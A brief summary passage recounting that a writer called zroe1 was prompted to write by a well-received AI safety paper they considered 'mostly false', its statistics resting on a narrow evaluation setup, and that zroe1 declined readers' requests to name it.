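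zroe1 had been prompted to write by a well-received safety paper that turned out to be "mostly false", with good-looking statistics that depended on a very specific evaluation setup. Readers asked which paper it was, but zroe1 didn't feel comfortable naming it.
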